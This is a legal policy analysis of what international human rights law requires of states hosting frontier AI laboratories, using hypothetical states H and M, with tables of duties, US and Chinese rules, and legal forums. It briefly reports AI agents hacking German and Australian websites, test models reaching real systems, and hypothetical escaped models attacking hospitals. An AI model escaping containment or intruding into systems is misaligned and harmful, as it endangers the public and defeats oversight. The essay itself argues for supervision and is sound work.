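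The International Court of Justice also expects states to seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger, and excuses only those that lack the capacity. The Inter-American judges cite a similar point from the International Law Commission, that a state need not prevent unforeseeable harm but must keep identifying which activities carry significant risk. So even if H could avoid jurisdiction by deliberately not asking about its laboratories, as the separate opinion in Yassin seems to allow, that would not satisfy due diligence.

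The most demanding version of the duty is the "enhanced due diligence" in the Inter-American Court's 2025 climate opinion. García Salamanca, in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, summarises it as a comprehensive, forward-looking risk assessment based on the best available science, with independent monitoring, transparency and access to remedies. This standard, too, comes from an opinion about climate change, not AI.

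### From the licence to the clean-up

The 2017 opinion contains the most useful list of duties. To prevent significant harm, a state must regulate and supervise dangerous activities, require impact assessments, prepare a contingency plan, and limit the damage if prevention fails. It must also cooperate with the states at risk and give the people affected access to information and to justice.

The Inter-American judges adopted a passage on regulation from Öneryıldız, the European case about an explosion at a rubbish tip. Under that passage, the rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must include procedures for finding shortcomings and mistakes at every level. For H's laboratory, this would mean rules on who may test a model's hacking abilities, who checks that the test environment is closed, and how staff report errors. In 2026, Anthropic's models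 reached real systems because of a setup mistake, and a compulsory check by a separate team might catch that kind of error.

Supervision must continue after the state has approved an activity, and must be stricter for riskier activities. The Inter-American judges required independent monitoring, with the means to investigate, punish and redress abuses. An inspector who saw only released products would miss the models most relevant to M, so H would need officials who could examine unreleased models and stop a test.

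The case law is most specific about the duty to assess risks in advance. The assessment must be complete before the activity starts, whether or not the activity needs a permit. An independent, technically competent entity must carry it out under the state's supervision. The assessment must also consider other existing projects and connected ones, such as the access road to a mine. For an AI laboratory, the connected projects would include the data centre where the model runs. An assessment of each developer in isolation would miss the danger that competition leads all of them to take fewer precautions.

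METR's reviews of Anthropic would not meet this standard by themselves. The reviewers were competent, but Anthropic chose what they saw and could have vetoed publication of one review. The Inter-American Court allows private bodies to make the assessment only if the state takes steps to ensure their independence.

The European Court of Human Rights adopted a similar rule in Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway, decided in October 2025. Environmental groups and young activists objected that Norway had granted licences in 2016 to look for oil in the Barents Sea without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The Court held that before authorising an activity that may contribute to dangerous climate change, a state must assess its effects in good faith, using the best available science, and consult the public while all options are still open. For oil, the assessment must include emissions from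 fuel burned abroad. Norway won because it could still make the full assessment before approving any production.

That outcome would help H, which could argue that training and testing are like exploration, so a full assessment can wait until the company wants to release the model. The comparison fails for a dangerous test, because looking for oil does not burn it, whereas a hacking test can do its damage during the test itself. All options are therefore open only before the test begins. The judgment is also of limited help to M, because the claim came from within Norway, under the right to private and family life, and the Court did not change its rules on jurisdiction.

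If the accident happens anyway, H must limit the damage at once, even if it took every precaution and does not yet know the cause. The Inter-American judges expected the state to contain the harm geographically, collect information about it, and warn the people in danger and the states likely to be affected. After an AI escape, containment would mean shutting down the servers, revoking stolen passwords and telling M which systems to disconnect. H needs a plan for this, and the same judges wanted states of origin to prepare one, with potentially affected states where appropriate.

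### Telling other governments

The duty to give advance notice would change current practice most. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm from hazardous activities, which the Inter-American judges cite repeatedly, set out the procedure. H must send M its assessment and wait up to six months for M's reply before deciding. The two must then consult, but H may go ahead without M's agreement if it takes M's interests into account. H may withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, provided it tells M as much as it can in good faith. If H sends nothing, M can ask for notice and explain its grounds for concern.

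This procedure suits a dam, which takes years to build and threatens a known neighbour. An escaped model could reach almost any country, and developers would treat a six-month wait before each hazardous test as a ban. Detailed warnings about what a model can do might also help criminals. A more workable version would have H report to a common body, using agreed tests and thresholds. At a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in 2026, the Secretary-General put safety first among four priorities. In remarks published by the United Nations, he argued that safety "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

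A duty to give notice after an escape raises fewer difficulties, and some cases have already called for it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website in spring 2026, and that news emerged in late September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website. The German case became public only in September. Neither case seems to have endangered lives, but a delay of months would be indefensible if an agent had reached a hospital.

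The Inter-American Court regards cooperation, unlike the other duties on its list, as a duty between states. But it counts H's compliance with that duty as "an important element" in judging whether H has respected and ensured the rights of people abroad, so M's residents could use H's silence towards M's government as evidence in their own case.

### What the UN rights office asks for

The office published its report on AI and due diligence, A/HRC/62/33, on 18 June 2026. According to García Salamanca, the report applies a long-established standard to AI, one with roots in the Trail Smelter arbitration and the 1949 Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The office thinks that AI's opacity, scale and long supply chains raise the level of care a state owes. It also judges states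 by what they ought to know, so a government cannot claim ignorance of risks that the scientific literature already documents.

OHCHR's recommendations would add detail to the Inter-American list. States should require human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of AI systems in use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. In higher-risk settings, supervisory authorities should have the power to investigate companies and order audits. If a state cannot reduce the risk enough, it should not deploy the system, or should prohibit that use. The areas the office has in mind are law enforcement, border management, welfare and the military, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

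Those areas show why the document is of limited use to M. It mainly addresses a government's use of AI on people within its reach, and refusing to deploy a system is too late when the danger comes from a test before deployment. The recommendation to assess a system throughout its life, starting with its design, would help M more. García Salamanca thinks the office's version of precaution effectively makes states prove that deployment is safe. Courts have not gone that far, as the Uruguay pulp mill case showed.

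The legal basis for cooperation also has a weak point. García Salamanca reports that the office derives it from Article 25 of the Covenant, which gives citizens the right to take part in their own country's public affairs. That is an odd foundation for duties towards people in other countries. The document proposes no way to enforce any of this and ends by offering states the office's advice.

Türk sent an open letter on frontier AI, dated 14 September 2026, to governments and AI developers, according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). He asked countries that host frontier companies to require the reporting of serious incidents, independent verification of what models can do, and human rights due diligence. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes his view that the "handful of States" hosting these companies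 have a "particular obligation" to make them act responsibly. He named the United States and China as the leaders and asked them to align their rules to prevent a race to the bottom.

Each demand has a counterpart in the 2017 opinion, which requires states to collect information about accidents, ensure independent assessments and supervise private activity. Türk adds the claim that a few states bear most of the responsibility. His words do not bind those states, but his reasoning matches the causal model, since only they can inspect the companies.

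In a February interview with UN News (2026), he compared AI with medicines, which companies must test for risks before they sell them. The analogy supports checks before release, but an AI system, unlike a drug, could escape the laboratory during testing and enter outside computer systems, including those of hospitals.

H would find it harder to plead that such measures are a disproportionate burden, because leaders of the AI companies have themselves called for some of them. Two days before the letter, Amodei proposed outside evaluation of models and more coordination between companies and between governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Türk welcomed the proposal but called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

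### What the United States and China have in place

The main federal measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027.

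California has binding rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and, as adopted, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. The law may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

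China's 2023 rules on generative AI make companies pass a security assessment before they offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The rules were written largely to control content, and they exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. That exemption would apply to the laboratory in H while its model is unreleased. Separate rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. On 3 November 2026 the national planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The planned standards could close the gap for unreleased models.

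| Duty | Source | What it would mean for a frontier laboratory | United States, December 2026 | China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate | OC-23/17; climate opinion of 2025 | Binding rules on containment, security and dangerous tests | Voluntary federal accord; binding transparency law in California | Binding rules for public services; life-cycle standards planned |
| Supervise | OC-23/17; A/HRC/62/33 | Inspectors who can examine unreleased models and stop a test | Company-hired auditors due by 31 December | Oversight of public services; development without a public service exempt from the 2023 rules |
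| Assess beforehand | OC-23/17; Greenpeace Nordic | Independent assessment before a hazardous test | Developers assess their own models under California's law | Security assessment before some public launches |
| Plan for accidents | OC-23/17 | A rehearsed way to shut a model down and warn other countries | California's safety frameworks must cover incident response | National emergency plan of 2025 includes AI security |
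| Limit damage and report it | OC-23/17; Türk's letter | Immediate containment and compulsory reports | Reports to California within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious cybersecurity incidents reported within hours |
| Notify and consult other states | OC-23/17; climate opinion of 2025 | Notice to M before a test that could harm it, and at once after an escape | Not part of the accord's reported commitments or California's law | Not part of the 2023 rules |
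| Hold back if the risk cannot be reduced | A/HRC/62/33; precautionary principle | No test until containment works | Occasional orders, such as the export directive of June 2026 | Regulators can suspend public services |
| Give access to information and justice | OC-23/17; OC-32/25 | Published risk findings and remedies open to foreigners | Published frameworks, but confidential incident reports | Complaint channels for users of public services |

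Neither country's measures were written with M in mind. The largest gap in the table is that none of them provides for warning foreign governments. The second is in the coverage of unreleased models, which California's law covers through the companies' own summaries and China's 2023 rules leave out.

H's lawyers could make a respectable case that the White House accord would satisfy due diligence if all six companies kept their promises. The UN rights office accepts a "smart mix" of voluntary and binding measures, and auditors who start work this month may accomplish more in the short run than a statute that takes years to pass.

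But the Inter-American Court requires the state to be able to investigate and punish, and no one can punish a company for breaking a voluntary promise. A company outside the accord owes nothing under it. Being external also does not make an auditor independent if the company hires it and can replace it, so the government would have to approve auditors, see their findings and protect them from dismissal. The standards due in January could provide for some of this. The American government showed with its June export directive that it can act forcefully, but acting case by case is not the system of supervision the courts describe.

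Comparison with other governments would also weaken H's case. García Salamanca reports that the UN rights office cites the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act as emerging models. The European act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. H would find it hard to call such precautions unreasonable when other countries impose them on the same companies.

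### What do supplier states owe?

Frontier AI depends on suppliers in a few other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of the memory. Developers also rent data centres wherever land and electricity are available. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reports that Türk, in his speech on 7 September, asked for red lines agreed by countries hosting AI "and those involved in its supply chains". According to CADE, his office also wants states to regulate infrastructure providers.

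A state that hosts the data centre is in nearly the same position as H. If the laboratory in H runs its test on servers in state S, the activity takes place partly in S, which is enough for paragraph 22 of General Comment 36 to apply. S can cut the power, which H cannot do from abroad. However, S may know only how much electricity the building uses. Due diligence might then require S to make operators report incidents, keep a working means of shutdown, and identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. It would be unreasonable to expect S to evaluate a foreign company's model.

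M's claim is much weaker against a state that sells chips or equipment. The seller has no control over what runs on a chip once it leaves the factory, and most chips do nothing dangerous. The harm would depend on decisions by a developer and a host government, so it would hardly be "direct" in the sense the UN Human Rights Committee requires. The Inter-American Court's 2025 contribution test would help M only in the Americas, if it extends beyond climate change at all.

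Influence may matter more than control here. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights welcomed a trend towards states regulating what their companies do abroad, though it did not call this a duty. It also quoted a UN committee's view that states must stop third parties from violating economic and social rights abroad when they have the legal or political means to influence them. The Netherlands has such influence because its advanced chip-making machines need export licences and regular servicing. It could refuse a licence for a buyer that supplies an AI laboratory with a record of uncontrolled escapes. The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted exports of these machines to China since 2023 for security reasons, so the power already exists.

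The law on complicity adds little to M's case. A state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state break international law. H's breach is its failure to supervise, and selling chips to a private laboratory does not help H commit that breach. M's argument would be stronger if H's own defence ministry ran the tests and the supplier knew they were reckless.

The supplier states have accepted more obligations than the main hosts. The Netherlands and South Korea are parties to the Covenant and allow individual complaints, while the United States does not allow such complaints and China has not ratified the Covenant. Taiwan cannot join the Covenant but has written it into its own law. A lawyer for M might therefore find it easier to bring a complaint against a supplier than against a host, but much harder to win it. Targeting suppliers could also harm M, because its hospitals and researchers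 use the same chips. Withholding chips makes sense against a particular dangerous project but not as a general policy.

### The no-harm rule

M's government could also rely on the no-harm rule. H owes this duty to M as a state, so M does not have to show that its residents are under H's jurisdiction. The 2025 climate opinion made the rule easier to use. Brunnée explains that some earlier judgments had seemed to require actual damage before a state could be in breach, and that the judges have now found that failing to take appropriate action may be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. M could therefore complain about an unsupervised laboratory before any accident, and ask H to stop the breach and not repeat it. It would need to prove damage only to claim compensation.

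This avoids the victim requirement that the complaints about nuclear weapons failed to meet, because a danger that falls equally on everyone in M is a danger to M.

The rule may not cover software, since the climate judges were writing about the environment and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles apply only to harm through an activity's "physical consequences", a phrase meant to exclude, for example, the effects of one country's monetary policy on another. A pathogen that escapes from H and spreads to M has physical consequences. An intrusion that switches off hospital equipment arguably does too, since patients die, but only data crosses the border. M could reply that Trail Smelter was about fumes only because smelters emit fumes, and that Corfu Channel, which did not involve pollution, rests on every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other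 states' rights.

The fullest argument against extending the climate opinion comes from writing on cyber operations. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2026), the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen warns that governments may borrow the opinion's language for cyberspace. He relies on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies there, which recognises a narrower duty than the environmental one. In Jensen's summary, a state has no duty to prevent or even monitor harmful operations from its territory, and its duty arises only when the harm is serious and the state actually knows about it.

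Under that version, H's duty would begin only when its officials learned that the model had escaped and was attacking M. They would then have to stop it if they could. Under the environmental version, H should have checked the laboratory before the test. M's claim about prevention depends almost entirely on which version applies. The difference is greatest when control of the model has been lost, because an order to stop may no longer have any effect.

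Jensen gives several reasons for the narrow version. Private companies and individuals carry out most online activity, so a duty to prevent harm would push governments to monitor their networks, which raises its own human rights concerns. States with little technical capacity could not comply. A duty to notify and consult would probably have prohibited operations such as Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities.

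The worry about surveillance is reasonable for the internet as a whole but has little force for frontier AI, because H can inspect a few laboratories without reading anyone's email. The states that host these laboratories are also among the most technically capable in the world. The point about Stuxnet explains why powerful governments resist the wider duty, but it does not show that the duty would be bad. It also concerns operations that governments run themselves, so it has little bearing on how they should supervise companies to prevent accidents.

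M might also invoke sovereignty, which the Tallinn experts thought a state violates by infringing another's territorial integrity or interfering with its governmental functions. Tsvetelina van Benthem, writing for EJIL: Talk!, asks whether a state breaches this obligation if its AI does either without anyone intending it. Some lawyers doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule of customary law. The obligation binds states, so it could apply if a test by Britain's AI Security Institute disabled M's tax system, but it would not apply directly to OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian website. For a private laboratory's conduct, M would again have to rely on due diligence.

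International lawyers have begun to address the gap. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that technology executives' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh is the former State Department adviser who wrote the 2010 memorandum on the Covenant. The International Law Commission is studying due diligence across international law, and its special rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, produced a first report in 2026. The commission has yet to settle what form its work will take. Governments will be able to comment, and an exposed state could use its comments to argue that the environmental standard should cover AI laboratories, before an accident forces a court to decide.

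## Where could a foreign government or population bring a claim?

M's government and M's people can use different routes, and their options depend heavily on which country H is. No international court can hear a case against the United States or China unless that state agrees, so most routes that apply to the main host states lead only to opinions, reports or recommendations. The table ranks the routes roughly by what they could achieve before an accident. After an accident, a lawsuit against the developer in H's courts would probably be the best option, because it could produce compensation.

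| Route | Who can start it | Host states it reaches | Main obstacle | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice | A majority of the UN General Assembly | All four | Winning the vote; an evasive answer | A non-binding opinion on what the law requires |
| Complaint under Article 41 of the Covenant | A state that has accepted the same procedure | United States, Britain | Diplomatic cost; no ruling at the end | A report on the facts, perhaps a settlement |
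| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Any person or group | United States | Causation; the US does not consider itself bound | Recommendations |
| Courts of the host state | Injured people, sometimes M's government | All four, in principle | Immunity of the state; proof | Damages, occasionally an order to stop |
| UN reviews and independent experts | Anyone can send information | All four, with gaps | Long intervals; no enforcement | Recommendations and published letters |
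| European Court of Human Rights | Individuals; parties to the European Convention | Britain, France | Jurisdiction | A binding judgment |

### An opinion from the International Court of Justice

The UN General Assembly can put a legal question to the Court by a majority of the votes cast, and no state has a veto. The climate request shows how a group of exposed states can succeed. Palau had tried in 2011 and 2012 but never reached a vote. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific took up the idea and persuaded Vanuatu to pursue it. Vanuatu led the diplomacy with other small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean. The Assembly adopted the request by consensus in March 2023, and the judges answered in July 2025.

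A request about AI could not count on consensus, so the nuclear weapons request of December 1994 is probably a better comparison. The Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether international law ever permitted the threat or use of such weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Russia opposed the request. In 1996 the Court's judges split seven to seven on the hardest issue, whether a state could lawfully use the weapons when its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote produced an answer that left the issue open. But in the same opinion the judges confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states, and lawyers have relied on that passage ever since.

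M's diplomats would have to draft the question carefully. In 2025 the judges could avoid deciding when a state has jurisdiction over people abroad, because the Assembly had asked broadly what states must do about emissions. A request on AI could ask directly whether people fall under a state's jurisdiction when a private activity on its territory endangers their lives, and whether the no-harm rule covers software. But asking directly is risky, because a narrow answer from the Court would damage M's case everywhere else.

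The opinion would not bind anyone, but Foster points out that advisory opinions often clarify binding law and that litigants and government advisers use them. A request to the Court is also easier to obtain than a treaty because it would not need the host states' consent, as useful red lines would. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed in September, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, did not include a request to the Court.

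M could also sue H in the same Court if both states accept its jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests. The United States did the same in 1985, during Nicaragua's case against it, and China has no general acceptance in place. Britain still accepts lawsuits, but not from current or former members of the Commonwealth, and it requires six months' notice of a claim. M could rely on the no-harm rule against Britain and obtain a binding judgment.

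The Marshall Islands sued Britain in 2014 for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The Court dismissed the case two years later, on the president's casting vote, because Britain could not have known that the two states were in dispute. M should therefore raise its complaint about a British laboratory with the British government well before it sues.

### A complaint by one state against another

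Article 41 of the Covenant lets one party complain to the UN Human Rights Committee that another is not fulfilling its obligations, if both have declared that they accept the procedure. The United States made its declaration when it ratified the Covenant in 1992. Britain has also made one, but France has not.

The UN Human Rights Committee reported that 50 states had made the declaration by March 2023 and appealed to the others to do so. An early United Nations report lists Austria, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, West Germany, Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Senegal, Sri Lanka and Sweden. Algeria, Argentina, Australia, Ghana, the Philippines, South Africa, South Korea and Ukraine joined later. India, Indonesia and Japan are among the parties that have not made it. A state can make the declaration at any time and complain about the United States immediately afterwards,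 but Britain accepts complaints only from states that made theirs at least twelve months earlier.

The procedure has four steps:

1. M writes to H, which has three months to explain itself.
2. If the two have not settled the matter within six months of H receiving the letter, either can refer it to the Committee.
3. The Committee checks that M's side has used the available remedies in H, meets in private and offers to mediate. It must report within twelve months.
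4. If there is still no solution and both states agree, the Committee appoints a conciliation commission of five people, which has another twelve months. The states then have three months to say whether they accept its report.

The whole process, including up to three months to agree on the commission's members, takes about three years if everyone meets the deadlines, and it doesn't end in a ruling. If mediation fails, the Committee's report contains only a brief statement of the facts, with both sides' submissions attached. The commission can add findings of fact and its views on a possible settlement.

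The main advantage for M is that a complaining state does not have to name a victim. That requirement, which defeated the complaints about nuclear weapons, applies to individuals, so M could allege just that H is failing to supervise its laboratories. M could also argue that the rule on domestic remedies should not apply. In inter-state cases, European judges and the UN's racial discrimination committee have waived that rule when the complaint concerns a general policy or practice and the complaining state provides some initial evidence of it. H's lack of rules for dangerous tests would fit that description fairly well.

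The United States would respond that the Covenant protects nobody in M. It could also withdraw its declaration at any time by notifying the UN, but this would not stop a complaint if M had already sent its first letter.

No state had used Article 41 when Reilly and Trout summarised a 2021 discussion among specialists in *Inter-state Complaints in International Human Rights Law*. ISHR, a Geneva organisation that trains human rights defenders, says UN treaty bodies have registered only three complaints between states. States brought all three in 2018 under the convention on racial discrimination, whose parties accept the procedure automatically. A 1954 draft of the Covenant would also have made the procedure compulsory and let states take unresolved complaints to the International Court of Justice, but governments removed both features before adopting the treaty.

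Qatar brought two of the three cases in March 2018, against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had cut off relations with it the year before. The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, or CERD, found both admissible and appointed conciliators. The governments then reached a diplomatic agreement and in 2023 agreed to discontinue the cases, according to Global Issues' *Resolution of ‘racism’ complaint brought by Qatar against UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2023). It is hard to tell how much the complaints contributed to this outcome.

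Palestine filed the third complaint, against Israel, in April 2018. CERD took until December 2019 to decide, over five dissents, that it had jurisdiction, and until April 2021 to declare the case admissible. The conciliators' report in CERD (2024) came out more than six years after the complaint. Israel rejected it in its response, *CERD Ad hoc “Conciliation Commission” Report* (2024), calling the process "devoid of minimal legal basis". In December 2025 the committee was still urging other governments to help carry out the recommendations, if necessary by sanctioning people and groups who incite segregation or racial violence, according to Scoop's *State Of Palestine V Israel* (2025).

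The case is still useful to M in one respect, because it required CERD to consider conduct outside the accused state's territory, an issue that ASIL's *Observations on Palestine’s Inter-State Communication Against Israel under the CERD* identified at the start. A complaint under Article 41 could similarly lead the Human Rights Committee to decide whether M's people are under H's jurisdiction before any mediation began. That decision might be more useful to M than the final report.

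Governments mostly avoid these procedures for political reasons. Graham Coop, a lawyer whom Reilly and Trout summarise, thinks states would rather raise human rights through diplomacy than formally denounce one another, and tend to complain only when they have some other interest at stake. An exposed state that buys its computing power or weapons from the United States would hesitate to bring a complaint against it alone. A joint complaint would spread the political risk.

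### Petitions to the Inter-American Commission

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which is separate from the Inter-American Court, can hear complaints against any member of the Organization of American States. For members that have not joined the American Convention, such as the United States, it applies the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. Article 1 of the declaration gives every human being the right to life and does not mention territory or jurisdiction. Anyone can file a petition, and the Commission has accepted cases against the United States from people outside the Americas. The petitioner must first go through the US courts, unless they offer no real remedy.

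The Commission has applied the declaration beyond a state's borders. In 1996 Cuban fighter planes shot down two small civilian aircraft in international airspace, killing four people. Three years later the Commission found that Cuba had violated their right to life. However, state pilots killed them, so the case supports M only on the point that a state can be responsible for harm outside its territory.

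The closest precedent for M is a petition that failed. Sheila Watt-Cloutier, chair of the Inuit Circumpolar Conference, and 62 other named Inuit filed it in December 2005 on behalf of all Inuit in the Arctic regions of the United States and Canada. They argued that the United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, was violating their rights to life, health, property and culture by refusing to limit its emissions. Thinning ice had made hunting and travel dangerous, and thawing ground was damaging homes. They wanted the Commission to recommend mandatory limits and a plan to help Inuit communities adapt.

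In November 2006 the Commission replied in a short letter that it could not process the petition at present because it did not have enough information to determine whether the facts would amount to a violation of the declaration. Watt-Cloutier asked for a hearing, and in March 2007 the Commission heard testimony from her and her lawyers about global warming and human rights in general, but it never reopened the petition.

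A similar petition would have better prospects now. The Inter-American Court has issued two opinions that treat control over a source of harm as jurisdiction, which gives the Commission legal support it lacked in 2006. A petition about one laboratory would also be simpler than one about a whole economy's emissions. But M's people would still have to show a sufficiently specific danger, and even if they won on every point, the Commission could only issue recommendations. The United States regards the declaration as a political text that creates no legal duties, and the Commission cannot take the United States to the Inter-American Court.

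The Commission can also ask a state for precautionary measures when people face a serious and urgent risk of irreparable harm. Petitioners don't have to finish their lawsuits first, and they can seek protection for a group whose members the Commission can identify by where they live. This could cover the population of M, which makes this the individual procedure best suited to harm that has not yet occurred. The United States has not treated such requests as binding, and in 2002 it rejected one about detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

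### Suing in the host state

M's people would find it very difficult to sue the American government. When the United States ratified the Covenant, it declared the treaty's main articles "not self-executing", so nobody can rely on them directly in an American court. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the government keeps its immunity for injuries suffered abroad, even if the negligence happened in the United States, and in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the American constitution. To sue over a future accident, M's people would also have to show that an injury is "certainly impending", the same problem they have before the Human Rights Committee.

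A claim against the developer is much more promising. M's people could sue it for ordinary negligence where it has its headquarters, without proving that any state owed them human rights. The main obstacle in the United States is a doctrine that lets judges send a case to a more convenient foreign court. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands in 1984, the Indian government sued the American parent company in New York on the victims' behalf. The judge dismissed the case in 1986 because the plant, the witnesses and most of the records were in India. Union Carbide settled in India in 1989 for $470 million. For a laboratory in California, the same reasoning would favour a trial in California, since the evidence would be there.

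Courts elsewhere have also become more willing to hear foreign claimants. In 2019 the British Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the mining company Vedanta in England over pollution from a copper mine. In May 2025 a German court in Hamm rejected a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, against the energy company RWE. He feared that a melting glacier would cause a lake to flood his house and wanted RWE to pay a share of the protection costs that matched its share of global emissions. The judges accepted that a German company could in principle be liable for such a danger abroad, even before any damage occurred. They rejected his claim because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1%.

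The Hamm ruling is encouraging for M on distance, but its treatment of probability is discouraging. The court found a 1% chance over 30 years too low to support a claim over one house, though it did not have to consider the same risk to a city. Even a successful claim for damages might be worth little after a catastrophe, since no developer could pay for a million deaths.

M's people could also sue the developer in M's courts. To collect on a judgment, they would need the developer to have assets in M that could be seized, or a court abroad willing to enforce the judgment. They could not easily sue H's government in M, because states are generally immune from suit in one another's courts.

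### Reviews and independent experts

Every party to the Covenant must report periodically to the Human Rights Committee, which questions the party's officials in public and then publishes recommendations. Civil society organisations can now submit their own reports, as Storey notes in a study of the Committee's exchanges with the United States over the death penalty. These organisations need not be based in the country under review, so a university or NGO in M could send evidence about H's laboratories.

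In Canada's latest review, after a submission from MiningWatch about Canadian mining companies abroad, the Committee expressed concern about alleged abuses and environmental harm linked to companies domiciled in Canada. It also noted that the post of ombudsperson for responsible enterprise had been vacant since 2025, according to Scoop's *UN Human Rights Committee Publishes Findings*. Domestic campaigners can quote such findings, and claimants can use them as evidence in later cases. For example, the racial discrimination committee relied entirely on its own earlier findings about Israel when it waived the rule on domestic remedies.

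The Committee reviews countries on an eight-year cycle and last examined the United States in 2023 and Britain and France in 2024, so a laboratory could release several generations of models between two reviews. The UN's financial crisis has added to the delay. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026), the Committee could not hold its autumn session in 2025.

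The UN's special rapporteurs, independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints, can act faster. They can write to a government or a company about an urgent danger without waiting for a court, whatever treaties the state has joined. They can therefore write to both Beijing and Washington, although neither has to answer. The UN later publishes the letters with any replies. Türk's office also intends to deal directly with the AI companies, The Next Web reports.

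### The European Court, for Britain and France

People in M can apply to the European Court of Human Rights even if M is not European. They must first use the British or French courts and then apply within four months. They would then probably lose on jurisdiction, as the Portuguese climate applicants did.

If M is a party to the European Convention, its government can bring the case. Reilly and Trout report that governments filed 28 such cases between 1956 and October 2021, seven of them since the beginning of 2020. The applicant state needs no legal interest and can act for people who are not its nationals, so Ireland could complain about a laboratory in London without naming a victim. The rule on domestic remedies is also looser, as it is under Article 41. But jurisdiction is no easier to establish when a state brings the case. The Court's advantage is that its judgments are binding, and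 it can ask a government to hold off while a case is pending if there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm.

### Must M's government use these routes?

M's people can avoid the question of extraterritorial duties by arguing that their own government must protect them from H's laboratory. The main authority is Ilaşcu v. Moldova and Russia, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2004. In 1992, separatists in Transdniestria, a Moldovan region that depended on Russian support, arrested four men. A separatist court sentenced Ilie Ilaşcu to death and the others to long prison terms. Moldova did not control the region, and the Court held Russia responsible for what happened there.

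The Court nevertheless held that Moldova had a duty towards the prisoners to take the diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures that were in its power and consistent with international law. It found that Moldova had done enough until Ilaşcu was freed in May 2001. After that, Moldovan officials kept negotiating with Russia and the separatists, but the judges found no sign that they had raised the fate of the three men still in prison, and held that Moldova had therefore violated the Convention.

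The case fits M imperfectly, since Moldova had lost control of part of its territory and M has not. M also faces a possible accident abroad rather than an imprisonment that has already happened. But the principle that a government must do what it can about a threat it cannot remove itself seems to apply at least as strongly to a government that controls all its territory. The German Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it held that Germany's constitutional duty to protect the climate includes seeking international solutions, because no state can stop global warming alone.

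Courts give governments wide freedom in foreign affairs, and the judges in Ilaşcu declined to say which measures Moldova should have chosen. A court is therefore unlikely to order M to file a complaint under Article 41 or to campaign for an advisory opinion. M's residents could more plausibly argue that their government must ask H what the laboratory is doing, raise the danger in its dealings with H, and prepare its hospitals for an attack on their systems. A government that did none of this after the incidents of 2026 would be in a position similar to Moldova's after May 2001.

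### What M could obtain, and what it may do by itself

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are separate from its articles on hazardous activities, set out what a state owes after a breach. H would have to stop the breach by starting to supervise the laboratory, though not necessarily by closing it. It might also have to guarantee that the failure will not recur, for example by passing a new inspection law. It would owe reparation for any injury it caused, by restoring the previous situation, paying compensation or formally acknowledging the wrong.

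Before an accident, M would mostly want the first two. Other parties to the Covenant could also demand them. Other states could do the same under the customary duty to protect the climate, and Foster notes that the 2025 opinion was the first in which the International Court of Justice acknowledged that any state may invoke a breach of such a duty. If the Court took the same view of AI, a large exposed state could act on behalf of a small one that was afraid to.

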